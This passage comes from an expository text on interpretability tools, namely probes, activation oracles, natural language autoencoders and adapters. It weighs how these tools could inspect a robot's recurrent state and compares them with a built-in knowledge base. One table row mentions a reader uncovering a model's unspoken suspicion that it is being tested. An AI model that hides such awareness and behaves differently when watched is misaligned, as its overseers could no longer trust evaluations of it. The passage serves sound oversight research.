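The experiments by Li and colleagues, the activation oracles and the natural language autoencoders all used transformers, so their results don't automatically apply to recurrent networks or to state-space models such as Mamba, which also compress the past into a state of fixed size. Probes are easier to transfer than trained readers that write English, because they need only vectors and labels. In the GATA experiments, a probe recovered relations from a recurrent state.

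Oracles and autoencoders are hard to apply to a robot because they begin as copies of the model they inspect, and a network that steers a robot can't write sentences. AVPO partly solves this with a small adapter that lets one language model read the activations of another. In principle, an adapter could also connect a language model to a robot's recurrent state. But AVPO learns from activations whose source text is known, and autoencoders start from written summaries. For a robot that learns from camera images, people would have to write descriptions of what it saw. The trained reader could then learn to write what a person would conclude from the images, which is the human simulator problem again.

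A recurrent state might be easier to inspect in one respect. A transformer's information is spread over many words and layers, while each autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reads one word at one layer. If a recurrent network has no other memory, its state contains everything it carries from one step to the next, so an inspector would know where to look. But because that single vector would hold everything, a short description would leave most of it out.

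### What an inspector can check

A built-in knowledge base and a reader of activations give an inspector different kinds of access:

| What the inspector wants to know | Built-in knowledge base | Reader of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Is the carrot in the fridge, according to the system? | Look up the fact or derive it from the rules | Decode an answer, then check it in another way |
| What does it mean if the fact is missing? | The stored facts and rules don't yield it | The network may lack it, or the reader may have missed it |
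| What will an edit change? | The rules determine the new conclusions in advance | Only a trial can show, and the edit may fail |
| Does the network carry anything else? | The knowledge base can't show this | The reader may reveal it, as with unspoken suspicion of a test |

The first three rows favour the knowledge base, provided that its symbols are accurately named. The last row is the reason to use a trained reader as well. In a hybrid, an inspector could use each to check the other. For example, the inspector could train a probe to decode the carrot's location from the recurrent state and compare the result with the stored fact. If the knowledge base lists the fridge and the probe indicates the drawer, either the network's state conflicts with the knowledge base or the probe is wrong. The inspector could then change the state in the direction the probe associates with the fridge, leave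 the knowledge base unchanged, and see whether the robot goes to the fridge.
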